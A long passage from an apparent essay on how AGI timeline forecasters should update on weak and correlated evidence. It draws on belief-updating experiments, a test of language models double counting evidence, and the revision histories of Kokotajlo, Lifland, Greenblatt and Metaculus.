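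Forecasters who updated in small steps also came closest to the right amount of movement, while those who updated in large steps moved far too much. This supports the 20% excess less strongly than it appears to, because both studies used data from the same tournament. In the recalculation, 65% of participants would have ended with better forecasts if their updates had been larger, which seems to point the other way. But a forecaster can move back and forth too much and still finish too close to where she started. One possible reason is that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in the laboratory work reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

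These results apply only partly to AGI timelines, because half of the tournament's questions closed within 81 days. A forecast that starts at 50% typically moves almost 15 points a week on a question that lasts 81 days, compared with 2.3 points on the question about 2035. Even the tournament superforecasters' average update of 11 points would be far too large to make every week on the 2035 question.

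The link between small updates and accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In 73% of the tournament's questions, timing was important and the event didn't happen, so gradually lowering a forecast as the deadline approached would have improved accuracy. On the remaining questions, the link was much weaker and not statistically significant, although far fewer forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. A question about whether AGI will arrive by 2035 will belong to this second group if AGI does arrive by then. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, and they can't rule out that small updates worked partly because political events developed gradually.

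Returning to the question often with new information is the habit most likely to carry over. Forecasters of AGI have less reason to copy the small steps, because those reflected good starting points and AGI has no base rate to start from. A forecaster who finds that her 50% was careless should still correct it at once, even though going straight to 20% produces a movement of 0.09, more than a third of her nine-year budget.

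## What mistakes do people make with weak and repeated evidence?

A forecaster can update too much because she misjudges the strength of individual results, or because she counts the same evidence more than once. Her published forecasts rarely show which error she made, since nobody knows the right likelihood ratios for AI news. Laboratory experiments can separate the two errors because the researchers choose the evidence and can calculate the correct answer.

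### Overreaction to a single weak signal

In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, a computer picks one of two decks at random and shows a card from it, and the participant states the chance that it picked the green deck. In one version, 55% of the cards in the green deck are diamonds, compared with 45% in the purple deck. A diamond therefore has a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or 1.22, and the correct answer after seeing one is 55%. A high result in the running example has almost the same ratio, 1.2.

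The 500 participants, recruited online, each answered 12 single-card questions. The researchers used 16 signal strengths, from cards that should move a person's belief to 50.5% to cards that should move it to 95%. Psychologists had mostly concluded that people underreact to evidence, but they had hardly tested weak evidence. A survey of 21 earlier papers with comparable experiments found none that used a signal less than 60% accurate.

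Participants underreacted to strong cards, as in the older studies, but overreacted to weak ones. They treated the very weakest cards as about twice as strong as they were. The switch came at an accuracy of about 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.8. On average, their answers fit a simple curve:

perceived weight = 0.882 × (true weight)^0.76

The table applies this curve to someone who starts at 50%.

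| True likelihood ratio | Correct credence | Credence on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| 1.8 | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 88.4% |

The errors at the top of the table are easy to miss, but they can add up. A forecaster who goes to 56% instead of 54.5% has given the result a third more weight than it deserves, and she may read hundreds of similar results.

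Augenblick and colleagues think people usually know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shade their estimate of its strength towards a moderate value. Several results fit this explanation. People who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning made larger errors in both directions, and errors shrank with practice. People who said they often followed the news overreacted less to weak cards. When the two decks were identical, 69 of 72 people correctly answered 50%. So people can ignore a worthless signal if they can see that it is worthless, but with AI news they usually can't tell whether a likelihood ratio is 1 or 1.02.

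The participants also chose badly when they had to pay for cards. At accuracies of 52.5% and 55%, a card cost more than it was worth, yet most people bought at least one. At 73%, the best choice was to buy three, but 81% bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the needless purchases.

### Does the pattern hold outside the card game?

The participants were shown each card's strength, but AGI forecasters aren't told how strong their evidence is. The published version of the study, from 2025, adds an experiment without stated strengths. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning before and after events in an imagined game. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about who will win, while one that takes the lead late in the fourth is strong evidence. The fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, compared with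 an outside statistical estimate. Augenblick and colleagues also repeated the card experiment with decks that weren't always equally likely, and got similar results. They note that Ba, Bohren and Imas confirmed many of the original findings in their own experiment.

The Betfair prices fit the same pattern, moving too much early in games and too little late in them. Augenblick and colleagues applied the same movement test to about 20 years of prices for S&P 500 options, whose value depends on where that share index stands on a fixed date, and found the pattern again. The option prices imply probabilities for where the index will end up. Months before that date, these probabilities kept moving back and forth although traders were learning very little. In the last two weeks or so, they moved by about the right amount or too little.

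The question about AGI by 2035 resembles an option years from expiry, so the market results suggest that people will overreact to most AI news. The comparison is loose. The researchers couldn't observe how strong each piece of market news was, so they used time to expiry as a stand-in, and prices far from expiry might move too much for some other reason.

The explanation also assumes that people notice a signal, know which way it points, and estimate its strength correctly on average. AI news often breaks these assumptions. Many people would skip an adoption survey, and two careful people can disagree about whether a record benchmark score favours short timelines at all. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a related model, which implies that people who neglect one feature of a signal overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but that neglecting several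 features at once can break this pattern. People can easily neglect several features of a benchmark score, such as who chose to publish it and whether the test questions had leaked.

### Underreaction to the number of signals

All participants in the first experiment answered questions about single cards before they saw three cards at a time. Three weak cards can justify the same credence as one stronger card, but people updated less on the three. They may have been insensitive to the amount of evidence, or they may have grown more cautious as the experiment went on.

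Older evidence makes the first explanation more likely. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the "strength" of evidence, such as how lopsided a sample is, from its "weight", such as the size of the sample. "Weight" here does not mean the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They found that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

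Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Five heads in five tosses favour a heads bias by 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1. Fifteen heads in 25 tosses are equally strong evidence, because the ten tails cancel ten of the heads, but the unbroken run looks far more convincing. In the same way, a month with five good AI results out of five seems more impressive than a year with 15 out of 25, even if the results are independent and the evidence is equally strong.

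### Hearing from the same computer four times

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people notice when several reports share a source. The participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. In one task, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75.

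One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw computer A's 12 and three messages from intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with one of the others:

- A and B: (12 + 9) / 2 = 10.5
- A and C: (12 + 10) / 2 = 11
- A and D: (12 + 0) / 2 = 6

The second group had the same information, because they could double each average and subtract 12 to recover the 9, the 10 and the 0. Someone who averaged the four messages would answer 9.88 and would in effect give computer A a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

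The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks, even though everyone had first passed a quiz that required them to calculate such averages. In the version with ordinary stakes, the error cost the second group almost half of what they could have expected to earn from accurate answers. Tripling the stakes made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the error.

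Most people either corrected almost completely for the overlap or just averaged the messages. Few corrected partly, even though the median of 9.1 suggests partial correction. People with better school grades and intelligence-test scores ignored the overlap less often. If AGI forecasters are similar, the median forecast after a big model release may fall between the forecasts of those who counted the release once and those who counted every score.

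Double counting exaggerates whatever the shared source reports. This makes people's answers too high in some cases and too low in others, but doesn't shift them up or down on average.

Enke and Zimmermann then looked for what removes the error. It disappeared when they used only two computers and one intermediary, whose message was already the right answer. When they added two more intermediaries, the error returned at about its original size, although participants could still have copied the first intermediary's message. The extra messages made the overlap harder to notice without making the arithmetic any harder.

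Drawing people's attention to the overlap also helped. In another version, people switched between tasks with independent messages and tasks with overlapping ones, and the instructions told them to watch which kind they had. Most then gave the correct answer. A hint that began "Think carefully about what the intermediaries do!" had a similar effect. Most people could evidently correct for the overlap once they realised they needed to.

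Experience helped much less. Enke and Zimmermann had people trade assets using the same kind of information and told them the true value after every round. Those who neglected the overlap still didn't learn to correct for it, and their errors distorted market prices. One reason may be that the wrong method sometimes gives a more accurate answer. In the task above, the container held 10 items, so the wrong estimate of 9.88 was closer than the correctly calculated 7.75. People forecasting whether AGI will arrive by 2035 will get even less useful feedback, because that question resolves only once.

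Imaginary items in a container are very different from AI news, but Enke and Zimmermann also found signs of the error with real newspaper reports on German economic forecasts. In those reports, one institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites three other empirical studies that found people neglecting correlation. The evidence from studies of social networks is more mixed, and Enke and Zimmermann list several whose results fit the error less well.

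### How the errors combine for a reader of AI news

Suppose a new model gets ten high benchmark scores, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the correlation between any two is 0.7 once the hypothesis is fixed. The ten scores carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, so a forecaster who starts at 50% should go to 56%. If she overreacts to each score as the card players did, and multiplies all ten ratios as if they were independent, she will go to 92%.

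Underreacting to the number of scores would reduce the weight she perceives in them, but nobody has measured by how much. The card experiment used at most three cards. At one extreme, she ignores the number and forms a single impression of the release, as if she had seen one score. If she underreacts less, the perceived weight might grow with the square root of the number, an assumption used only for illustration. The table compares the ten scores from one release with ten independent results.

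| How she combines ten high results | Ten scores from one release | Ten independent results |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 56% | 86% |
| Overreacts to each and counts all ten | 92% | 92% |
| Overreacts to each, with the number's effect reduced to its square root | 68% | 68% |
| Overreacts, but forms one impression whatever the number | 56% | 56% |

Each of the bottom three rows has the same figure twice because she ignores correlation. In the last row, her errors cancel for the release, so she gets the right answer, but the same method would leave her 30 points too low after ten independent results. In the square-root row, she is 12 points too high for the release and 18 too low for the independent results. The same person can therefore overreact to a launch and underreact to a year of separate, modest results.

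How the news is divided up also affects how much she overreacts. Ten independent items, each with a ratio of 1.03, should together take her from 50% to 57%. On the fitted curve, she would go to 59% if she read them as one combined item, but to 65% if she updated on each separately and added up her perceived weights. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that their curve's result depends on how the evidence is divided. If the curve applies to AI news, a person who updates after every headline will overreact more than one who reads a monthly summary, unless her insensitivity to the number of items offsets the difference.

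These figures combine results from two experiments with different people and tasks, and neither experiment tested the errors together. In both, participants answered within minutes and knew how the researchers had generated the evidence. A forecaster has longer to think and can look up where a result came from, which should help her. But she has to guess the likelihood ratios and the correlations, which probably makes her errors larger and certainly makes them harder to detect.

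### Do AI forecasters make the same mistakes?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether language models' forecasts follow logical rules. For example, a model's probabilities for an event and for its opposite should add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. The paper doesn't test Bayesian updating separately, because it already checks conditional probabilities. But a model could give sensible conditional probabilities beforehand and still change its forecasts too much when the event actually happens.

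*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies the martingale condition, which here means that a model's expected belief shouldn't drift as it generates a long series of answers to one question. The paper proves that this is equivalent to every later answer having the same probability distribution as the next one, given the answers so far. The condition tests whether a model's belief is stable when it sees only its own answers, so a model could pass and still misjudge news.

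The closest counterpart to Enke and Zimmermann's experiment is a preregistered test by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They gave four commercial models 2,976 problems in which two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, and told the models exactly how strong that dependence was.

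Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three reports if they are independent, one if they are copies, and 1.70 or 1.27 at two levels of dependence in between. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched these values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the reports too much weight at every level, and treated three copies as worth about 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to its starting probability. The two accurate models ran with some reasoning switched on and the other two without, so the difference in accuracy may partly reflect this setting.

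Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to count each source only once. This made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. Opus and Sol lost even more accuracy on independent reports, because they followed the instruction faithfully and discarded good evidence. Their typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. A person who has just learned about double counting could make the same mistake by treating a whole year of AI news as a single result.

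The test presents reports together, so it doesn't show whether a model would update consistently over months. The models also didn't have to work out which reports shared a source, as an AI forecaster reading real news would. Many of the Bonn students missed that step.

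## How have published AI timelines moved in practice?

Published AI timelines have moved by decades since 2018, and several have moved both earlier and later since 2025. To judge whether a forecaster moved by the right amount, an outsider needs her probability for the same event by the same date, given at two or more times. Most forecasters publish only a median year, but many also give their reasons, which show how much of a revision came from new results.

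### Two forecasters since 2018

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have unusually long records of AGI forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists both men's medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the two men announced in April 2026.

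| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
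| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo originally stated his first two entries as probabilities. In 2018 he gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised that to 40%. A likelihood ratio of less than 1.6 is enough for that change, but it looks like a move of twenty years when the probabilities are converted to rough medians. By November 2020 he gave a 50% chance by 2030 to a different event, a "point of no return" after which people could do little more about the risks from AI. That point could come before AGI, so the drop from 2050 to 2030 may partly reflect the change of event. The list does not include a reason for the drop.

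In 2021, Lifland roughly shared the view that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a huge scale, had a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. In July 2022 he said about 20%. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, so his probability for 2036 must have been above 50%. A consistent forecaster at 10% has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%, and one at 20% has at most a 40% chance. In 2021, Lifland should therefore have thought such a rise fairly unlikely, but not so unlikely that it proves a mistake. The comparison is approximate because he switched from forecasting transformative AI to forecasting AGI along the way.

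Going from 10% to 50% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 9, about what twelve independent high results would provide if each had a ratio of 1.2. Lifland attributes the 2022 step to two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), on which he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress. He doesn't remember exactly why he moved to 2038, but thinks faster progress such as GPT-4 was probably a reason. He has also forgotten why he then moved to 2035, except that it was partly because he spent time with people who had shorter timelines. Nobody can now tell whether those people knew things he didn't, which would justify moving towards their view, or had been watching the same models, in which case he counted some evidence twice.

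His later revisions are better documented, and most of them came from changes to his forecasting model. In December 2024, early versions of the *AI 2027* model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI systems had done better than he'd guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In April 2025, two variants of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. He set his own median at 2030 because the model might be wrong, and added a year for AGI. Corrections to the model, along with evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, then moved his estimate to 2033. A replacement model moved it to 2035, where it had been in mid-2024.

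Correcting a spreadsheet error can be a good reason to change a forecast, but it isn't evidence about AI progress. Lifland's moves to 2033 and 2035 came mostly from corrections, so they are weak evidence that AI progress slowed down in 2025.

Several newspapers made a different mistake when they compared the year in *AI 2027* with the new model's output. That year was the one its authors thought most likely, which is the mode of their distribution. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so comparing 2027 with his January 2026 median of December 2030 overstates the delay by a year. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that used Lifland's settings.

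### Greenblatt's three probabilities for one date

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 25% at the start of 2025 to about 15% that August, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). By March 2026, he had raised it to just under 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

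In early 2025 he thought a leap in AI progress was plausible that year, in which models might, for example, reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August. Progress was fast but fell short of that. The time horizon's doubling time dropped from about 185 days in 2024 to 135, and several much bigger training runs brought no large jump. He gave only a 25% chance that models would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and expected automated research engineering to take well over a year more from that point.

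The same evidence had much less effect on Greenblatt's forecast for the start of 2033, which went from 50% to 45%. A year of steady, fairly fast progress made both a sudden breakthrough and an imminent plateau look less likely. Greenblatt saw the lower chance of a plateau as a reasonable case for raising the 2033 figure, but thought the absence of a breakthrough outweighed it.

A reader objected that Greenblatt might be overreacting to a single release. The reader suggested that GPT-5 might have been unimpressive because OpenAI wanted a small, cheap model to put pressure on Anthropic's prices, or wanted to avoid alarming the public. Greenblatt replied below the Redwood Research post that most of his update didn't come from GPT-5. He had used its release as an occasion to write up the whole year, and he conceded that a different title would have been more accurate. His reply is consistent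 with the post, which argues mainly from what failed to happen in eight months. But the post gives figures only for the start of 2025 and for August, so it doesn't show how much he had already updated when GPT-5 came out.

In 2026 he moved the other way. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed well above his expectations. He didn't think this justified much of an update by itself, since some new models are bound to be large improvements. Then Opus 4.6, and probably Codex 5.3 and 5.4, beat his expectations again.

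Greenblatt had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take a person months or years, provided the AI could easily check its own work. Anthropic's Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself, and he got similar results with his own tools. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about twenty times as long. He also expected a large increase in training compute in 2026. But he thought AI systems still had quite bad judgement in many fields, and that it was improving substantially more slowly than their ability to do long tasks.

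Greenblatt's 2026 figure of 30% is for a weaker milestone than the 15% figure. It marks the point at which a company would rather fire all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, where losing the humans would slow work by only about 5%, he gives perhaps 26%, so the change in definition accounts for about four of the fifteen points between the two figures.

If a consistent forecaster's estimate is 15%, it has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 30%, and at most a 58% chance of reaching 26%. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt should have given at most an 88% chance that his estimate would fall from 25% to 15%. The fall and the recovery together could therefore have had about a 50% chance, so the reversal within a year was not a sign of poor reasoning.

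His movement, the sum of his squared changes, was 0.10² + 0.11², or about 0.022. Starting from 25%, he should have expected a total of 0.19 by the end of 2028. At an even rate, about 0.055 of that would have come by March 2026, so he moved less than half as much as expected. This doesn't show that he underreacted, since evidence needn't arrive evenly and these three figures miss any swings between them.

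His uncertainty hardly changed, which can also be reasonable. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whether a year of data should make its forecast less uncertain. The group replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily grow if timelines lengthened, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

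In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of full automation by about mid-2028. He then looked at his views more closely and wrote that his timelines were slightly longer than he had said, though he had learned nothing new about AI in between. If a week of thought can noticeably change a forecast, an observer shouldn't read much into a change of two or three percentage points.

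### What changed in April and August 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their timelines to an "automated coder", defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

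Kokotajlo and Lifland switched to the new version of METR's task suite, added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to their data, and cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. All three changes come from METR's measurements, so a reader should count them as roughly one piece of evidence.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, after seeing how impressive Opus 4.6 was. The best 80% horizon in April was about an hour and a half. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, a rough calculation shows that the change reduced the number of doublings still needed from about 12 to 10.4.

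- With the old doubling time and threshold: 12 × 5.5 = 66 months
- With only the new doubling time: 12 × 4 = 48 months
- With the new threshold as well: 10.4 × 4 = about 42 months

The faster trend moves the date forward by 18 months, and the lower threshold moves it forward by another six. The group's actual model lets doublings speed up, so its dates are earlier and the two changes contribute in different proportions. Still, perhaps a quarter of Kokotajlo's revision came from a change in what he thought AI would need to be able to do.

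Lowering the threshold may count Opus 4.6 twice, because the model's long time horizon had already made the trend steeper. "Impressiveness" could mean that the model could do long tasks, in which case Kokotajlo used the same fact twice. It could also mean that the model was more useful than its time horizon suggested, in which case the lower threshold reflects something METR's chart didn't capture.

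Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner. They reasoned that if nobody at the AI companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so some people expecting it must count at least slightly in its favour. This is conservation of expected evidence, and it also shows why the update should be small, since some researchers at AI companies would probably expect fast progress whether or not they were right.

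A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update asked what might change the group's minds next. The group named a clearly accelerating METR trend, reliable measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, and perhaps revenue. Its 16 August update used programmer speed-up and revenue as additional ways to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

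Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But the methods are less independent than they look, because the same few people chose the settings for all three and the methods feed into the same larger model. The group admitted that it might have unconsciously picked settings that confirmed its existing views, although it had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing them.

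The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group had previously been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing development. Such a clarification can change a published forecast by itself. For example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and think a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening. Her overall probability is then 52%. If she starts reporting the 60% instead, her published forecast rises by eight percentage points without any new evidence.

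OpenAI's Astra model didn't influence the August numbers, because the group already expected increasingly powerful models every few months. By early October, the group had published no newer timelines update.

### Panels and crowds

Group forecasts are harder to interpret because the group's members change over time. Over five years, the median expected wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. But a median can shift in either direction without anyone updating their view. It can fall by years, for example, if some forecasters with long timelines lose interest and newcomers with short ones join.

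The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report has a more stable panel, but its medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If one expert gives that a 90% chance and another gives it 60%, and both have a conditional median of 2050, they give AGI by 2050 a 45% and a 30% chance respectively. An expert could therefore move from one view to the other without changing her published median. The panel's definition of AGI also includes a cost limit that Kokotajlo's lacks, so part of the roughly twenty-year gap between their forecasts may come from the difference in definitions. These medians alone can't show whether the panel has updated too much or too little.

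Metaculus's many short-term questions give a better idea of whether its forecasts drift predictably. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* tests the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion that the forecasts have momentum. It uses about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to check whether a rise in the community median on one day predicted another rise the next. Overall, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall slightly the next. The likely cause is noise, because a stray forecast moves the median and later ones undo the change.

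Questions with more predictions behaved differently. On the largest, the correlation between one day's change and the next seemed to be about 0.1, so a rise of five points would predict another half a point the next day. The author says he had to torture the data to find even this and isn't convinced that it's real. Metaculus's aggregation method could produce a little lag, since it takes about √n new predictions to substantially shift the median of n forecasters.

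A commenter asked whether the author had tried the test with log-odds. That would have been a mistake, because the log-odds of a rational credence can drift on average even though the credence itself doesn't. For example, a perfect forecaster at 80% might be equally likely to move to 70% or 90% next. Her average credence would stay at 80%, but her average log-odds would rise from 1.39 to 1.52, so the test would wrongly find momentum in her forecasts.

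Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked for a consistent bias in questions about AI. Among 41 questions that asked whether some development would happen by a given date, the median forecasts implied that about 17.5 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5%. Dillon warned that they probably weren't, because faster or slower AI progress affects many questions at once. For example, a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of questions would make the variance of the total five times as large and raise the chance of 11 or fewer to about one in six.

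His other results were also inconclusive. Of 16 questions about quantities, eight resolved on the side of faster progress and eight on the side of slower progress. Only two answers fell within the middle half of the community's distribution, where about eight should have been, so the forecasters were much too confident in both directions. These results don't support moving all of Metaculus's AGI dates earlier or all of them later. Both studies mostly concern questions that closed within a few years, so they provide little evidence about drift in forecasts for the 2030s.

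### Did small results add up to any of the large revisions?

Most revisions had more than one cause. The table sorts the causes that the forecasters themselves gave.

| Revision | New results | Model, definition or threshold | Reflection and other people's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2022: 2060 to 2050 | Two benchmarks | | |
| Lifland, 2024: 2038 to 2035 | Forgotten | | Time with people who had shorter timelines |
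| Kokotajlo, February 2025: 2027 to 2028 | Slower gains from pretraining, indirectly | | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
| Lifland, April to November 2025: 2031 to 2035 | Some programmers slowed down by AI | Model corrected, then replaced | |
| Greenblatt, 2025: 25% to 15% | No leap in eight months | | |
| Greenblatt, 2026: 15% to 26% | Several strong releases, very large projects | Weaker milestone, if one uses the 30% | Slight lengthening after more thought |
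| Kokotajlo, April 2026: late 2029 to mid-2028 | METR's data, revenue | Threshold cut from three years to one | Company researchers' views |

Greenblatt's 2026 revision is the best candidate for an accumulation of small results, since he says that the first releases alone would have meant little. Whether the releases together could justify the revision depends on how closely related they were. If each of the five models had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and they were independent, they would take him from 15% to about 31%, which is more than he moved. If they instead had a correlation of 0.7 given the hypothesis, they would take him only to 18%, and the rest would have to come from the large software projects and the other evidence.

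Greenblatt seems to have handled this dependence fairly well. He judged Opus 4.6 against what he expected after seeing Opus 4.5, which is the right comparison. He also warned against double counting AI's help with AI research. His forecast already assumed that progress would speed up as AI got closer to automating that research, so he didn't add this as a separate reason. But he considered the demonstrations of month-long and year-long projects strong evidence, because he hadn't thought AI could do them yet. His revision looks like a few medium-sized surprises on top of a run of smaller ones, which fits a change that needs a total ratio of only about 2.

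The largest revisions are the hardest to explain. No reason is recorded for Kokotajlo's 2020 move to a forecast of 2030, and Lifland has forgotten most of the reasons for his 2024 revision. Many small results might well have produced both revisions, since people rarely remember the individual items that gradually changed their minds. People can also credit a later argument for the effect of earlier evidence. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028, he named the argument by Lifland and Jurkovic as his main reason, but suspected he had found it convincing because events like the pretraining slowdown had already shaped his intuitions.

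Other forecasters' agreement doesn't settle the matter either, because their judgements may not be independent. In August 2025, Kokotajlo gave his median as late 2029 the day after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose assessment he recommended and broadly agreed with. Both men lengthened their timelines that month, but counting the changes as two independent judgements would overstate the evidence.

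Such revisions would be much easier to check if forecasters wrote down their expectations in advance. In August 2025 Greenblatt predicted that METR's time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years, and by early 2026 he put the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months. Readers can therefore see how far progress beat his forecast. His estimate of a 25% chance of month-long tasks at 80% success by the start of 2028 is useful for the same reason. He gave full automation by the end of 2028 a 15% chance, so by his August numbers, reaching the milestone on time could have raised that chance to at most 60%. If he had also written down how much each smaller result along the way would change his forecast, an outsider could add up those changes and compare the total with his next forecast.

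## How can a year of AI results be combined without counting anything twice?

A forecaster can combine a year of results by grouping those with a common cause, giving each group a single likelihood ratio, and multiplying the groups' ratios together. With the results of 2026 and the illustrative ratios used here, this raises her probability from 50% to about 58%. Multiplying a separate ratio for every result would raise it to 79%.

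### What the starting credence already includes

Her 50% dates from 1 January 2026, and she closes the tally on 12 November. She should choose both dates in advance, because someone who keeps counting until a striking result appears will overstate how striking the year was. She also has to use the same definition of AGI all year, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's.

The 50% already reflects everything she knew on 1 January, including facts that somebody republishes later. For example, on 16 April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence that three of four capability metrics had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models. Such models had been around since September 2024, so by January she had seen more than a year of their scores. She can leave the report out unless it showed her something in those scores that she had missed.

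She also needs the latest value of each measure. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold.

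If she had scored the August statement as slight evidence for long timelines, she should now delete that entry. Keeping it and adding another for November would count two readings of the same quantity as separate evidence. The change was also smaller than it looks. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

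### Five capability results from one family of models

She keeps five capability results from 2026:

- Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader.
- Claude wrote a C compiler almost entirely by itself.
- A preview of Claude Mythos reached a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours.
- The same preview reached an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than double the previous record.
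- Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had before.

She gives each a ratio of 1.3, which may be generous. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 16-hour figure for Mythos requires only 50% success on software tasks, and that the model is not far off the ECI's trend. Someone who had expected the trend to continue would use ratios closer to 1.

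If the five were conditionally independent, their joint ratio would be 1.3⁵, or 3.7. But they all concern Claude models, and mostly software. Three of them use METR's tasks, and two of those three come from the same model. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI, and the best guess in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that it contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's index does. So she treats the five as one group with a correlation of 0.7. That is about what Krakauer found between benchmarks after removing their trends, though nobody has measured it for these five. The group's weight is then

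5 × ln 1.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 1.31 / 3.8 ≈ 0.35

which is a joint ratio of about 1.4.

### Why the ECI is not a sixth result

The forecaster shouldn't count the ECI in addition to the benchmarks that go into it. If she had already scored all of them, the ECI would have a ratio of exactly 1, because she could have calculated it from them. In practice she will have scored only a few, so the ECI would still give her some information about the others.

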